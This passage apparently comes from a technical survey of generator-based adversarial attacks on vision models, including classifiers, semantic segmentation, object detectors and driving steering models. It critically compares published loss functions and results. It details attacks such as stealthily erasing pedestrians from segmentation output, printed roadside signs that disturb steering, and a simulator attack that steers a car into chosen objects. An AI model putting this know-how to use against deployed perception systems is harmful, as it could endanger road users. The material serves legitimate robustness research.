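Without queries, the attacker can't correct the surrogate, so the generator has to learn perturbations that work on many models. GAP trained its generator on the surrogate's ordinary classification loss, as *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes. A year later, Naseer and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced this with a relative loss. Let $a_k$ be the surrogate's raw score for class $k$ on the original image and $a'_k$ its score on the altered one. The generator maximises

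$$-\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}.$$

The ordinary loss has the same form without the subtracted $a$ terms. It depends only on the altered image's scores, while the relative loss depends on how far each score has moved.

Suppose a surrogate scores an original image 8 for its true class and 2 and 1 for two other classes. At the start of training, the perturbation has no effect, so the altered image has the same scores. The surrogate's probability for the true class is 0.997, and the ordinary loss has a slope of only 0.003 with respect to the true class's score. Under the relative loss, all three differences between the altered and original scores are zero, so the fraction inside the logarithm is one third and the slope is 0.67. The generator therefore gets a strong signal even from an image that the surrogate classifies very confidently.

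Naseer and colleagues attribute the stronger attack to these larger gradients. But their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels changes in the overall size of gradients, so the benefit may come more from balance. The relative loss gives more influence to images the classifier is confident about, which otherwise have very little compared with uncertain ones. They trained generators on paintings to attack ResNet-152, changing each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. Switching to the relative loss raised the fooling rate from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121.

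The surrogate in Naseer and colleagues' method is an ordinary classifier with frozen weights, although they call it a "discriminator". No network is trained to tell real images from altered ones, so the method is not a GAN.

#### Unfamiliar pictures and unfamiliar models

The paper's best-known claim is that a generator trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images can fool ImageNet classifiers about 99% of the time. However, these other images replaced only the generator's training data. To get those results, the attacker still used a surrogate model trained on ImageNet, and so on the same classes as the target.

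The surrogate in the harder test was ChexNet, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet classifiers, again with a limit of 10.

| Generator's training pictures | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generator, random noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
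| Comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

With medical images and a medical surrogate, ChexNet, the attack on ResNet-50 was only four points better than random noise. ChexNet is a DenseNet-121, but the DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet was the hardest network to fool. A shared architecture evidently helps the attack little when the two networks have learned such different tasks.

The paper's conclusion gives success rates of about 88% and 72% in this setting. The attack needs a limit of 32 to reach those rates, and at that limit random noise alone changes 61.1% of VGG-19's labels and 39.9% of DenseNet-121's.

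### Disrupting the surrogate's features

Zhang and colleagues wanted to attack classifiers for unknown tasks, using only ImageNet pictures and ImageNet models. They argue that a loss based on a surrogate's final layer ties the generator to ImageNet's classes, which a classifier of house numbers doesn't use. Middle layers respond to more general features, which different models may share. Their Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA) therefore minimises the cosine similarity

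$$\cos\big(f^L(x'),\, f^L(x)\big),$$

where $f^L$ is the output of a middle layer of the surrogate. Lu and colleagues' SSAE used a similar loss, but on the last features before the class decision. BIA needs no labels or discriminator, and the generator trains for a single pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million training images.

One variant adds random normalisation, which changes the brightness and contrast of the training images to imitate other datasets. ImageNet pictures, for example, vary about twice as much in brightness as SVHN's pictures of house numbers.

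The next table gives average accuracy on four tasks the generator had never seen: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten classes of everyday objects and animals) and SVHN. Average accuracy was 85.4% without an attack, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. All attacks had a limit of 10. SSP, which also disrupts features, was the strongest of the four per-input attacks compared.

| Attack | VGG-16 as surrogate | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-169 |
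|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, per input | 74.2% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 76.8% |
| SSP, per input | 67.2% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| Relative-loss generator | 66.0% | 74.3% | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| BIA | 59.9% | 59.9% | 64.6% | 66.7% |
| BIA with random normalisation | 57.3% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 62.9% |

Zhang and colleagues say that their methods consistently beat earlier ones. On these averages, the normalised version does beat the relative-loss generator, by 7.7 points across the four surrogates, but plain BIA does worse than that generator when the surrogate is DenseNet-169.

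Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the normalised attack cut accuracy from 74.3% to 20.8% on CIFAR-100, but only from 96.0% to 88.0% on SVHN. An attacker with no information about the target wouldn't know which of these results to expect.

### When the generator learns the surrogate's quirks

A generator trained against one surrogate can lower its loss as much by exploiting weaknesses unique to that model as by exploiting weaknesses that other models share. Naseer and colleagues' fooling rates on ImageNet, with the relative loss, ImageNet training pictures and a limit of 10, show how much the target's architecture matters.

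| Surrogate | Fooled VGG-16 | Fooled VGG-19 | Fooled ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 52.6% |
| VGG-19 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 53.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.4% | 93.3% | 99.0% |

VGG-16 and VGG-19 are versions of one design, and an attack made for either works almost perfectly on the other. This agrees with earlier findings, cited in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), that related architectures have similar adversarial perturbations. The success rate falls by about half when the target is ResNet-152.

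Transfer in the other direction works much better, so similarity can't be the whole explanation. VGG networks may be easier to fool. In the ChexNet test, random noise also changed VGG-19's labels more often than those of the other two networks.

The same experiment gives more direct evidence of overfitting. The generator fooled VGG-16, the model it had trained on, far more often than an older universal perturbation made for that network, which succeeded on 78.3% of images. But on ResNet-152, which the generator had not trained on, the older perturbation succeeded on 63.4% of images, nearly 11 points more than the generator. Longer training doesn't solve this in general. It improved transfer to an ordinary Inception-ResNet but weakened transfer to a version of that network trained on adversarial examples.

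#### More than one surrogate, more than one generator

Attacking several surrogates at once makes the attack depend less on the quirks of any one model. Baluja and Fischer found this for generators on MNIST, and larger tests of per-input attacks show the same effect. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran iterative FGSM with momentum against ResNet-50 alone and against four convolutional networks together. With a limit of 16, using the four networks raised the success rate against two transformers, from 14.5% to 32.2% for ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% for Swin. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, while transformers divide it into patches and compare these with each other, so the two types may rely on different features.

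*NAT* (2025) tries to get variety from the generators instead. It reports that existing generators often produce the same pattern whatever the input image, a collapse that success rates can hide. *NAT* trains each generator to disrupt a single neuron in a middle layer instead of the whole layer. Targeting different neurons produces different generators, and an attacker who can send a few queries can try several of them on the target. *NAT* reports that this improved transfer considerably over a single generator. The attacker uses the queries only to choose between trained generators, so this takes far fewer queries than distillation.

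### Do generators still beat per-input attacks?

In 2019, Naseer and colleagues had good evidence that generators fool hidden models more often than per-input attacks do. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16, their generator trained on paintings fooled ResNet-152 on 98.9% of images, compared with 59.2% for the best per-input attack they tested. But per-input attacks have improved a great deal since then.

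Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs, all with a limit of 16. The table below averages their untargeted success rates over three convolutional targets (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The last column gives the benchmark's own average over 13 models, including ResNet-50 and five defences.

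| Attack | Type | Convolutional targets | Transformers | All 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | Generator, feature loss | 99.0% | 78.9% | 75.1% |
| Naseer and colleagues' | Generator, relative loss | 97.8% | 60.8% | 69.6% |
| DSVA | Generator, transformer features | 90.0% | 53.0% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator, edited gradients | 86.7% | 23.8% | 52.2% |
| DIM | Per input | 64.8% | 40.5% | 49.6% |
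| MEF | Per input | 93.6% | 81.6% | 77.5% |
| DRA | Per input, retrained surrogate | 96.5% | 82.0% | 86.4% |
| OPS | Per input | 98.7% | 94.8% | 91.2% |

Of the generators, only LTP and the one by Naseer and colleagues keep a large lead over DIM, a per-input attack from the 2019 comparison that computes gradients on randomly resized and padded copies of the image. GE-AdvGAN is less than three points ahead of DIM across all 13 models and well behind it on transformers. The best generator is level with OPS, the strongest per-input attack, on convolutional targets, but OPS is nearly 16 points ahead on transformers and leads by about the same margin across all 13 models. LTP fooled ViT on only 53.5% of images, while OPS fooled it on 90.6%.

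The successful per-input attacks avoid depending on one version of the surrogate. OPS applies random transformations and perturbations and combines the resulting gradients. MEF looks for a perturbation whose neighbours also fool the surrogate, on the theory that it will also fool a slightly different model. A generator could train on similar variations, as BIA does with random normalisation, so generators may not remain at a disadvantage.

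Newer generators haven't closed the gap in this benchmark. LTP and Naseer and colleagues' generator are the two oldest entries in the category, and the five newer ones average between 42.9% and 58.5%. One of these, DiffAttack, runs a separate search for each image instead of training an attack generator. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) also runs a search, using the latent space of a ready-made generative model to find perturbations that transfer between architectures.

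The attacks had equal budgets but may have used different surrogates. The per-input attacks in the table used ResNet-50 or, for DRA, a retrained version of it. ResNet-50 is the benchmark's stated default, but Wang and colleagues don't name the surrogates for the generators. DSVA learns from two self-supervised transformers. GE-AdvGAN fooled ResNet-50 on 68.1% of images and VGG-16 on 90.1%, which would be odd if ResNet-50 had been its surrogate. The results are therefore good evidence that a well-chosen per-input attack can beat the published generators, but weaker evidence about which method works better with the same surrogate.

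Generators still need only one forward pass per image, while the per-input attacks in the benchmark take ten steps, and OPS needs gradients from many altered copies at each step. An attacker with a thousand photographs and no deadline would do better with OPS, but one who has to alter live video might accept a generator's lower success rate because it is faster.

Both types of attack succeed less often when the attacker chooses which wrong label the model should give. Even with 300 steps per image, OPS reached the chosen class in only 37.7% of attempts across the 13 models. The best attack in that comparison, L2T, averaged 56.6%, including 100% on its own surrogate and less than 3% on each of four defences. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) trains a generator for this task using the features that a network computes for original, altered and real target-class images.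 Earlier generators relied on class decisions. Features may transfer better than decisions here too, but disrupting the features of the original image is not enough, because a targeted attack has to make the hidden model recognise a specific class.

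## Attacks on scene understanding

Software that interprets whole scenes makes many predictions, so an attack generator has to learn perturbations that disturb many of them at once, rather than change one prediction per image as in an attack on an ordinary classifier. A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel with a class such as road, car or person, which means 524,288 predictions for a street photograph of 1024 by 512 pixels. Multi-label classifiers list all the objects in a picture, and object detectors also draw a box around each one. Some driving models turn video frames into steering angles.

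### Scoring half a million answers

For an image with $n$ pixels, an attacker typically tries to raise the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} H\big(f_j(x'),\, y_j\big),$$

where $f_j(x')$ is the target model's prediction for pixel $j$, $y_j$ is that pixel's true class and $H$ is the usual classification loss. Averaging creates a problem that a single-label attack doesn't have. $H$ has no upper limit, so the generator can keep raising the average by making wrong pixels more confidently wrong, while other pixels stay correct. Some attacks therefore give more weight to the pixels they haven't yet disturbed.

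The standard measure of damage is the fall in mean intersection-over-union (mIoU). The intersection-over-union for a class is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to it, divided by the number that belong to the class, are assigned to it, or both. The mIoU is the average over classes. Suppose a picture has 80 road pixels, 15 car pixels and 5 person pixels, and the model labels all of them correctly before the attack, so the mIoU is 1.

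| Effect of the attack | Wrong pixels | Road | Car | Person | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 road pixels become car | 5% | 94% | 75% | 100% | 90% |
| 5 person pixels become road | 5% | 94% | 100% | 0% | 65% |
| 40 road pixels become car | 40% | 50% | 27% | 100% | 59% |

Erasing the person lowers mIoU almost as much as mislabelling half the road, because mIoU weights every class equally, however few pixels it has. The drop shrinks as the number of classes grows. Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from German cities, has 19 classes, so a model that missed every pedestrian but made no other important mistakes would score only about 5 points lower.

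### One pattern for every street

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues introduced GAP, the generator that several later papers used for comparison, in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They trained it against ImageNet classifiers and against FCN-8s, a segmentation network, using almost the same design for both. The image-specific version takes a photograph and outputs a perturbation. The universal version turns one fixed pattern of random noise into a single perturbation for all photographs. Both versions shrink any perturbation that exceeds the size limit, add it to the photograph and clip the result to valid pixel values.

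For an untargeted attack, the generator minimises $-\log H$, where $H$ compares the model's predictions with the true label map. Because of the logarithm, raising $H$ from 1 to 2 reduces the loss as much as raising it from 10 to 20. For a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a complete label map $t$, and the generator minimises $\log H$ with $t$ in place of the true label map. GAP has no discriminator. Poursaeed and colleagues report that adding one gave worse results, but they give no figures.

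The table shows the results on Cityscapes, with limits given in brightness levels out of 255. A successful untargeted attack leaves a low mIoU, while a successful targeted attack makes a high share of pixels match the chosen map.

| Attack | Measure | Limit 5 | Limit 10 | Limit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, universal | mIoU left | 12.8% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| Untargeted, image-specific | mIoU left | 6.9% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
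| Targeted, universal | Pixels matching | 79.5% | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Targeted, image-specific | Pixels matching | 87.0% | 96.3% | 98.2% |

At a limit of 10, adapting the perturbation to each photograph helped the untargeted attack as much as doubling the limit. But the universal perturbation was already strong, perhaps because photographs taken from a car have similar layouts, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. The targeted universal perturbation looked like the label map it was meant to produce.

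Poursaeed and colleagues don't report a baseline for the targeted figures, even though many road pixels in a chosen street map will match the model's predictions before any attack. Their generator also barely improved on an earlier universal method, which builds its perturbation step by step and reached 80.3%, 91.0% and 96.3% at the same three limits.

An image-specific perturbation took 133 to 336 milliseconds to generate, depending on the generator's architecture. This rate of three to eight images a second is too slow for ordinary video. A universal perturbation is generated once and then only has to be added to each frame. The generators for both kinds were trained against FCN-8s, the network they attacked, and the segmentation experiments did not test whether the perturbations transfer to other networks.

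### Redrawing the scene

*AdvSPADE* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2019) replaces the photograph instead of adding noise to it. It builds on SPADE, a GAN that generates a realistic picture from a label map. Given a map with a road, two cars and a row of trees, SPADE fills in colours, textures and lighting. A second network, the encoder, turns a real photograph into a noise vector that represents its style.

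AdvSPADE keeps SPADE's three discriminators and its other losses, which compare generated and real pictures by their features, and adds a fooling loss. If $G(z,s)$ is the picture painted from noise $z$ and label map $s$, the fooling loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\log \text{Dice}\big(f(G(z,s)),\, s\big).$$

The Dice loss is 0 when the predicted regions match the true ones and 1 when they don't overlap. A Dice loss of 0.1 gives a fooling loss of 2.3, and a Dice loss of 0.9 gives 0.11. Since the Dice loss can't exceed 1, the generator can't reduce the fooling loss for a region any further once the model's prediction no longer overlaps it.

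Shen and colleagues attacked DRN-105 on Cityscapes and UperNet-101 on ADE20K, a dataset of varied scenes with 150 classes. DRN-105's mIoU was 75.6% on real photographs, 62.0% on ordinary SPADE images and 1.0% on AdvSPADE images. Redrawing the scene alone therefore lowered mIoU by nearly 14 points, and the fooling loss accounted for the rest of the drop. For UperNet-101, the figures were 42.0%, 40.3% and 1.1%.

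#### A strict test of success

They also counted an attack as successful only if the model mislabelled more than 95% of the pixels. The next table compares attacks on DRN-105. Its running times come from a later version of the work, *Fooling Semantic Segmentation in One Step via Manipulating Nuisance Factors*. Houdini and DAG are per-input attacks that can target segmentation models. The noise search is the unrestricted attack that looks for suitable input noise for a trained GAN.

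| Attack | mIoU left | Successful images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 8 | 3.6% | 22.2% | 30 |
| Houdini, limit 8 | 1.3% | 80.4% | 40 |
| DAG | 1.4% | 73.8% | 30 |
| AdvGAN, limit 8, heavier fooling loss | 5.5% | 7.8% | 0.2 |
| Noise search | 46.1% | 0% | 35 |
| AdvSPADE | 1.0% | 84.4% | 0.25 |

Attacks that leave similar mIoU can have very different success rates. PGD left only 2.6 points more mIoU than AdvSPADE, but its success rate was about a quarter of AdvSPADE's. A model that still recognises most of the road can easily get more than 5% of the pixels right, even if it misses nearly every other class.

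Shen and colleagues conclude that attacks with a norm limit have little effect on segmentation models. Houdini's result contradicts this, because the attack came within four points of AdvSPADE's success rate while changing no pixel by more than 8 levels. Houdini ran 300 steps and PGD only 12, so PGD may have stopped too early. The similar running times are odd given that difference and are probably only a rough guide.

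They also conclude that AdvGAN suits only classification, but the suggested settings they used may have been at fault. Their adapted version left the segmentation network with an mIoU of 26.4% when changes were limited to 8 and 35.1% when they were limited to 32, and a well-trained generator should not get weaker when allowed larger changes. GAP had already cut another segmentation network's mIoU to 2.1% with a limit of 10.

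In AdvSPADE's ablation, as in AdvGAN's, losses meant to preserve realism also strengthened the attack. Removing the loss that compares discriminator features lowered the success rate from about 84% to 57.6%, and removing the one that compares features from a separate VGG network lowered it to 56.0%. Both changes also made the pictures less realistic. The ablation kept the discriminators, so it doesn't show whether AdvSPADE needs them.

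#### Does the picture still match its map?

An AdvSPADE picture, like an image made from noise, may not show what the attacker asked for. Online workers judged whether generated pictures matched the label maps paired with them. Half of the pairs were deliberately mismatched. The majority vote was correct for 94.4% of the Cityscapes pairs and 98.0% of the ADE20K pairs.

The test checks the scene as a whole, so a picture could omit a distant pedestrian and still clearly match its label map. Shen and colleagues report a separate comparison in which workers chose the picture that better matched the label map. They chose the generated picture over the real photograph 49.2% of the time for Cityscapes and 46.6% for ADE20K. Because the workers weren't asked to judge realism, this doesn't directly show that the generated images pass as photographs.

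The attack transferred well on ADE20K. Four other networks had an mIoU of 31.7% to 40.9% on ordinary SPADE pictures and 7.8% to 11.0% on AdvSPADE pictures. On Cityscapes, Shen and colleagues report an average drop of only about 15 points from ordinary SPADE pictures. An attacker who can't train against the target would therefore lose much of the effect on street scenes.

### Changing only the pedestrians

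An attack that mislabels 95% of a street produces a map that no street could have, and a person or a simple check could notice it. Chen, Wang and Crandall (2022), in *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, tried to change selected labels and leave the rest alone. They designed three attacks on the classes "person" and "rider":

- Removal makes people disappear into their surroundings. The desired label for each person pixel is the model's own second choice, so someone in front of a wall tends to become wall.
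- Insertion adds people who aren't there, using a person-shaped mask from another source.
- Displacement removes the real people and inserts false ones elsewhere.

The generator takes the photograph and outputs a perturbation of at most 10 levels. Its loss compares the target model's output with the edited label map at every pixel, including those that should keep their labels. In place of a discriminator, a second branch shares the generator's early layers and learns to segment the original photograph, on the theory that a network must locate objects to change their labels precisely. Adding this branch increased the share of person pixels successfully removed in Cityscapes from 62.9% to 74.7%.

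The two measures of each attack are the share of selected pixels that got the intended label and the share of the other pixels that kept their original label. BDD100K and Mapillary are collections of street photographs.

| Data | Removal | Insertion | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 74.7% / 91.4% | 91.3% / 92.8% | 67.7% / 88.7% |
| BDD100K | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 66.5% / 90.6% |
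| Mapillary | 68.4% / 96.4% | 78.7% / 88.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

Even when 91.4% of the other labels are kept, the attack changes many pixels by accident, because those other pixels make up most of the picture. If people cover 2% of a 1024 by 512 photograph, removing them would relabel about 7,800 person pixels as intended and about 44,000 other pixels by accident. The accidental changes may be hard to see along the edges of objects, where segmentation models often make mistakes anyway, but a large patch of road labelled as building would be obvious.

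When an attack removes pedestrians from the output, the errors are harder to notice for two reasons. Streets without pedestrians are common, so a check for impossible scenes would not flag the result. The usual scores also change little, because "person" is only one of the 19 classes in the mIoU, and Shen and colleagues' 95% test would count the attack as a failure. For a car, though, a missed pedestrian could matter more than many mislabelled patches of sky.

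Chen and colleagues support the claim that the attacks are stealthy with sample pictures, some of which show traces of the removed people. They didn't test whether people or a detector could spot the attacks. Their experiments also used single images, and a system that compares successive frames might detect that a pedestrian has vanished in the middle of the road.

A generator about twice the size of the target model removed at least 96% of the selected labels on all three datasets, while one 0.3% of the target's size removed 45.5% to 60.6%. Chen and colleagues also used the largest generator to test removal on models trained on other street datasets, and report success rates of 93.0% to 97.2%. They don't say clearly whether these rates cover only the selected pixels. If they cover all pixels, an attack that changed nothing could also score above 90%, because most pixels are supposed to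 keep their labels.

### Scenes with several objects

Generators trained on ImageNet learn from pictures with one main object. *GAMA* (Aich, Ta and colleagues, 2022) trains its generator on Pascal VOC and MS-COCO, whose photographs often contain several objects. The surrogate is a multi-label classifier, which can label the same image both "sofa" and "bottle". CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, provides further training signals.

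Before training, GAMA prepares captions such as "a photo depicts car and bicycle" for pairs of objects that appear together in at least one training photograph. For each photograph, it draws a random set of these captions and picks the one that CLIP considers the worst match. Let $u$ and $u'$ be the surrogate's middle-layer features for the original and altered images, $p$ CLIP's features for the original image and $q$ its features for the badly matching caption. The loss has three parts:

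$$\cos(u, u') \;-\; \tfrac{1}{K}\|p - u'\|_2^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{K}\Big(\|u' - q\|_2^2 + \max\big(0,\, a - \|u' - u\|_2\big)\Big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of features and $a$ is a chosen margin. The first part separates the altered image's features from the original's, as BIA does. The second moves them away from CLIP's representation of the original, and the third moves them towards the wrong caption while keeping them at least $a$ from where they started. The surrogate and CLIP stay fixed during training, and there is no discriminator.

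It isn't obvious why the CLIP terms should help, since they compare the surrogate's features directly with CLIP's and the two networks weren't trained to use the same coordinates. The 200th feature may respond to wheels in one network and to grass in the other. Aich and colleagues found in an ablation that each added term strengthened the attack. Repeating the ablation with random vectors in place of CLIP's would show whether the meaning of the captions matters or any varied set of directions would work.

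#### How GAMA transferred

The table shows the average accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers, which was 73.8% without an attack. All attacks had a limit of 10. TAP is another generator that disrupts middle-layer features.

| Training photographs | Surrogate | Best earlier generator | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | VGG-19 | 35.8% (BIA) | 19.6% |
| Pascal VOC | ResNet-152 | 36.4% (BIA) | 22.4% |
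| Pascal VOC | DenseNet-169 | 36.7% (BIA) | 26.1% |
| MS-COCO | VGG-19 | 17.1% (TAP) | 19.8% |
| MS-COCO | ResNet-152 | 24.5% (TAP) | 23.2% |
| MS-COCO | DenseNet-169 | 29.5% (TAP) | 12.0% |

Aich and colleagues say that GAMA beat its closest rival in every case, but TAP was stronger with MS-COCO and VGG-19. GAMA's advantage was large and consistent only with Pascal VOC. BIA and TAP may have been at a disadvantage there because they depend on a hand-picked layer of the surrogate, and Aich and colleagues suspect that a layer chosen for ImageNet suits other datasets badly.

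GAMA also transferred from classifiers to object detectors. Four detectors had an average precision of 59.4% on clean MS-COCO images, where a box counted as correct if it overlapped the true one by at least half. A GAMA generator trained on Pascal VOC with ResNet-152 as the surrogate reduced this to 12.1%, compared with 26.4% for BIA.

A defender can check whether the objects that a model reports ever occur together, and reject a scene with, say, a sofa and an aeroplane. Aich and colleagues scored attacks by combining the share of plausible label pairs with the misclassification rate, and GAMA scored best. GAMA's captions contain only pairs that occur together, which may steer the errors towards believable scenes.

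### One attack for several kinds of segmentation

Semantic segmentation gives all cars the same label. Instance segmentation outlines each car separately and ignores background such as sky, while panoptic segmentation does both. *GenSeg* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes all three as producing masks with categories, so the same loss can be used to train generators for each task.

GenSeg has a part called a "discriminator", but it is a pre-trained ResNet-50 with frozen weights, so the method isn't a GAN. The ResNet supplies features $F_j$ for each position $j$ in the original image and $F'_j$ in the altered one. One loss is

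$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos(F_j, F'_j)\,\big(1 - D(F_j, F'_j)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how different the two sets of features are. The cosine gives the most weight to positions that the attack has hardly changed, which addresses the problem with averages described earlier. In an ablation, this weighting increased the loss of mIoU from 43.5 to 55.4 points.

The other loss uses the true masks to compute an average feature vector for each class. It pushes each pixel's features away from the average for its class and brings the class averages closer together. For example, the features of car pixels should become less typical of cars, and the average for cars should move closer to the averages for roads or people. The generator needs the masks only during training.

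#### Across models

With a limit of 8, GenSeg attacked seven semantic segmentation models on Pascal VOC and reduced their mIoU from 76.1–82.5% to 22.8–34.4%. GenSeg had learned from a convolutional network, but two recent Mask2Former models built on Swin, a transformer, still lost 56.2 and 50.1 points, which is good evidence that the attack transfers between architectures.

The evidence is weaker for the other tasks. On Cityscapes, instance segmentation models lost about two thirds of their average precision, and panoptic models lost 58% to 67% of their panoptic quality, a score that combines recognition with mask accuracy. All eight models extracted their features with a ResNet-50, the same architecture as GenSeg's frozen network. Zhang and colleagues describe GenSeg as independent of any source model, but its ResNet-50 is effectively a surrogate.

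GenSeg also beat transferred per-input attacks on every semantic segmentation model, by 14 to 35 points of mIoU. Those attacks ran for only five steps each and included SegPGD and CosPGD, which are aimed mainly at fooling the model whose gradients they use. The comparison did not include the input-transforming attacks that outperformed generators on ImageNet.

#### Across datasets and tasks

Zhang and colleagues next attacked models trained on datasets other than the generator's. These models lost between 28.4% and 45.7% of their original mIoU. Generators trained on ADE20K, which has the most classes, transferred best. Both victim designs again used a ResNet-50.

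The hardest test used a generator trained for panoptic segmentation on Cityscapes to attack semantic and instance segmentation models trained on other datasets, so the task changed as well as the dataset. The table compares this generator's effect on semantic segmentation with that of a generator trained for semantic segmentation on Cityscapes.

| Victim | Victim's data | mIoU lost, same task | mIoU lost, different task |
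|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | Pascal VOC | 21.9 points | 20.2 points |
| DeepLabv3 | Pascal VOC | 27.3 points | 16.7 points |
| PSPNet | ADE20K | 11.7 points | 6.6 points |
| DeepLabv3 | ADE20K | 12.5 points | 7.4 points |

When the task changed, the attack lost little of its effect in one case and about 40% in the other three. Instance segmentation models lost 18% to 24% of their average precision. Without results for random noise of the same size, it is hard to know how much of these smaller losses the generator caused. Such noise had a noticeable effect on ImageNet classifiers in earlier tests.

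### A printed sign in moving video

All these attacks change pixels in a digital image, including sky and road that an attacker could not physically alter. *PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) limits the attack to one roadside sign. The aim is a printed advertisement that looks normal to people but makes a driving model steer wrongly as the car approaches. The same picture therefore has to work in many frames, at different sizes and angles.

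PhysGAN is a real GAN with a fooling loss, and it targets a steering model that processes 20 frames at a time. The generator makes one sign from features that the steering model's own convolutional layers extract from the original video. The discriminator compares this sign with the original advertisement. PhysGAN also pastes the sign into every frame, stretching it to match the position and angle of the real billboard, and gives the altered video to the steering model.

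Steering is a number, not a class, so the fooling loss depends on the error $\ell$ between the model's output for the original and altered videos:

$$\beta\, e^{-\ell/\beta}.$$

The loss starts at $\beta$ when the sign has no effect and approaches zero as the error grows. Each further increase in error therefore lowers the loss by less, which helps prevent the fooling loss from overwhelming the discriminator. The attack requires the steering model's weights, and Kong and colleagues tested it only on the models used to train it.

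#### Digital and outdoor results

For the digital tests, they inserted sharp McDonald's and Apple Watch advertisements into seven driving scenes, because the signs in the original videos were too blurred. Outdoors, they printed the altered advertisements, pasted them on a roadside board and recorded a car driving past. They analysed the videos afterwards, so the steering errors did not affect how the car drove.

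The table gives the mean squared steering error for Dave-2, a steering model from Nvidia. The digital figures are averages over the seven scenes. Kong and colleagues adapted RP2, an earlier method for making physical attacks, to steering.

| Attack | Digital | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the whole frame | 160.8 | Not possible |
| FGSM on the sign only | 10.7 | Not reported |
| RP2 | Not reported | 23.5 |
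| PhysGAN | 103.4 | 73.9 |
| Random noise on the sign | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| Original sign | 3.4 | 2.1 |

The biggest loss of effect came before printing, when restricting FGSM to the roadside sign cut the squared error it caused by 93%. Some of that loss may be due to Kong and colleagues computing this version from the middle frame alone. PhysGAN kept most of the effect within the same small area by training on the whole video.

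Printing weakened the attacks less consistently. The error PhysGAN caused in Dave-2 was 29% lower outdoors than in the digital scenes, but the error was higher outdoors for two other steering models, Cg23 (99.2 against 73.5) and Rambo (87.6 against 81.0). The scenes were different, so these comparisons can't isolate the effects of ink, light and the camera, but they show that a printed attack can remain strong under favourable conditions.

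The test conditions were very favourable to the attack. Kong and colleagues recorded the training videos on the same stretch of straight road as the tests, and used them to train both PhysGAN and Dave-2, the steering model under attack. The attack might do much worse on another street or in different weather.

#### How large and how long

The largest steering error PhysGAN caused in any single frame was 21.85 degrees in digital tests and 19.17 degrees outdoors, though Kong and colleagues describe these figures as maximum errors in the average steering angle. Averaged over the 20 outdoor frames, the error was 7.2 degrees for the Apple sign and 4.8 degrees for the McDonald's sign.

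Most of the error came in the later frames, when the car was closer and the sign filled more of the picture. The Apple sign caused an average error of 3.2 degrees in the first ten frames and 11.2 in the last ten, while the error from the McDonald's sign rose from 1.3 to 8.3. The recordings covered the last 70 feet at 20 miles per hour, which takes about 2.4 seconds, so the large errors lasted little more than a second if the frames were evenly spaced.

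A third test examined where such errors might lead. A human drove at 5 miles per hour and turned the wheel according to the calculated steering errors, treating each second as one frame. Kong and colleagues chose this over a virtual simulator, arguing that simulated results may not carry over to real roads. With PhysGAN's sign, the car reached the kerb after 10 seconds, 1.5 metres off its path. It drifted 1.09 metres with RP2, 0.29 with random noise and 0.47 with the original sign. The last two figures suggest that the driver's own inaccuracy accounts for up to half a metre. The errors also had more time to take effect at this slow speed than in normal driving, so the test is at best a rough substitute for a car that steers itself.

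### When the car responds to its own mistakes

Recorded video leaves out the feedback of real driving, where each steering error changes the camera's next view and the model may then correct itself or the error may grow. Jeon, Yook and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Object-Aware Steering Attacks for Autonomous Driving Systems*, included this feedback by testing in a simulator. They again targeted Dave-2, but their attack altered the camera images directly, so the attacker must already control the camera feed.

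The generator, which trains without a discriminator, receives each frame and the position of an object found by a separate detector. It learns to bring the steering model's output close to the angle that points at that object. The attack has to produce a particular angle and adjust it as the view changes, whereas an untargeted attack like PhysGAN only has to cause a large error.

In 40 simulated trials with stationary objects, the attack made the car hit the chosen object 90% of the time. Random perturbations led to collisions in 17.5% of trials, and the unaltered system collided in 10%. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, the intended and actual angles differed by about 0.01 on average for each type of object. The attack evidently kept control of the steering despite the feedback.

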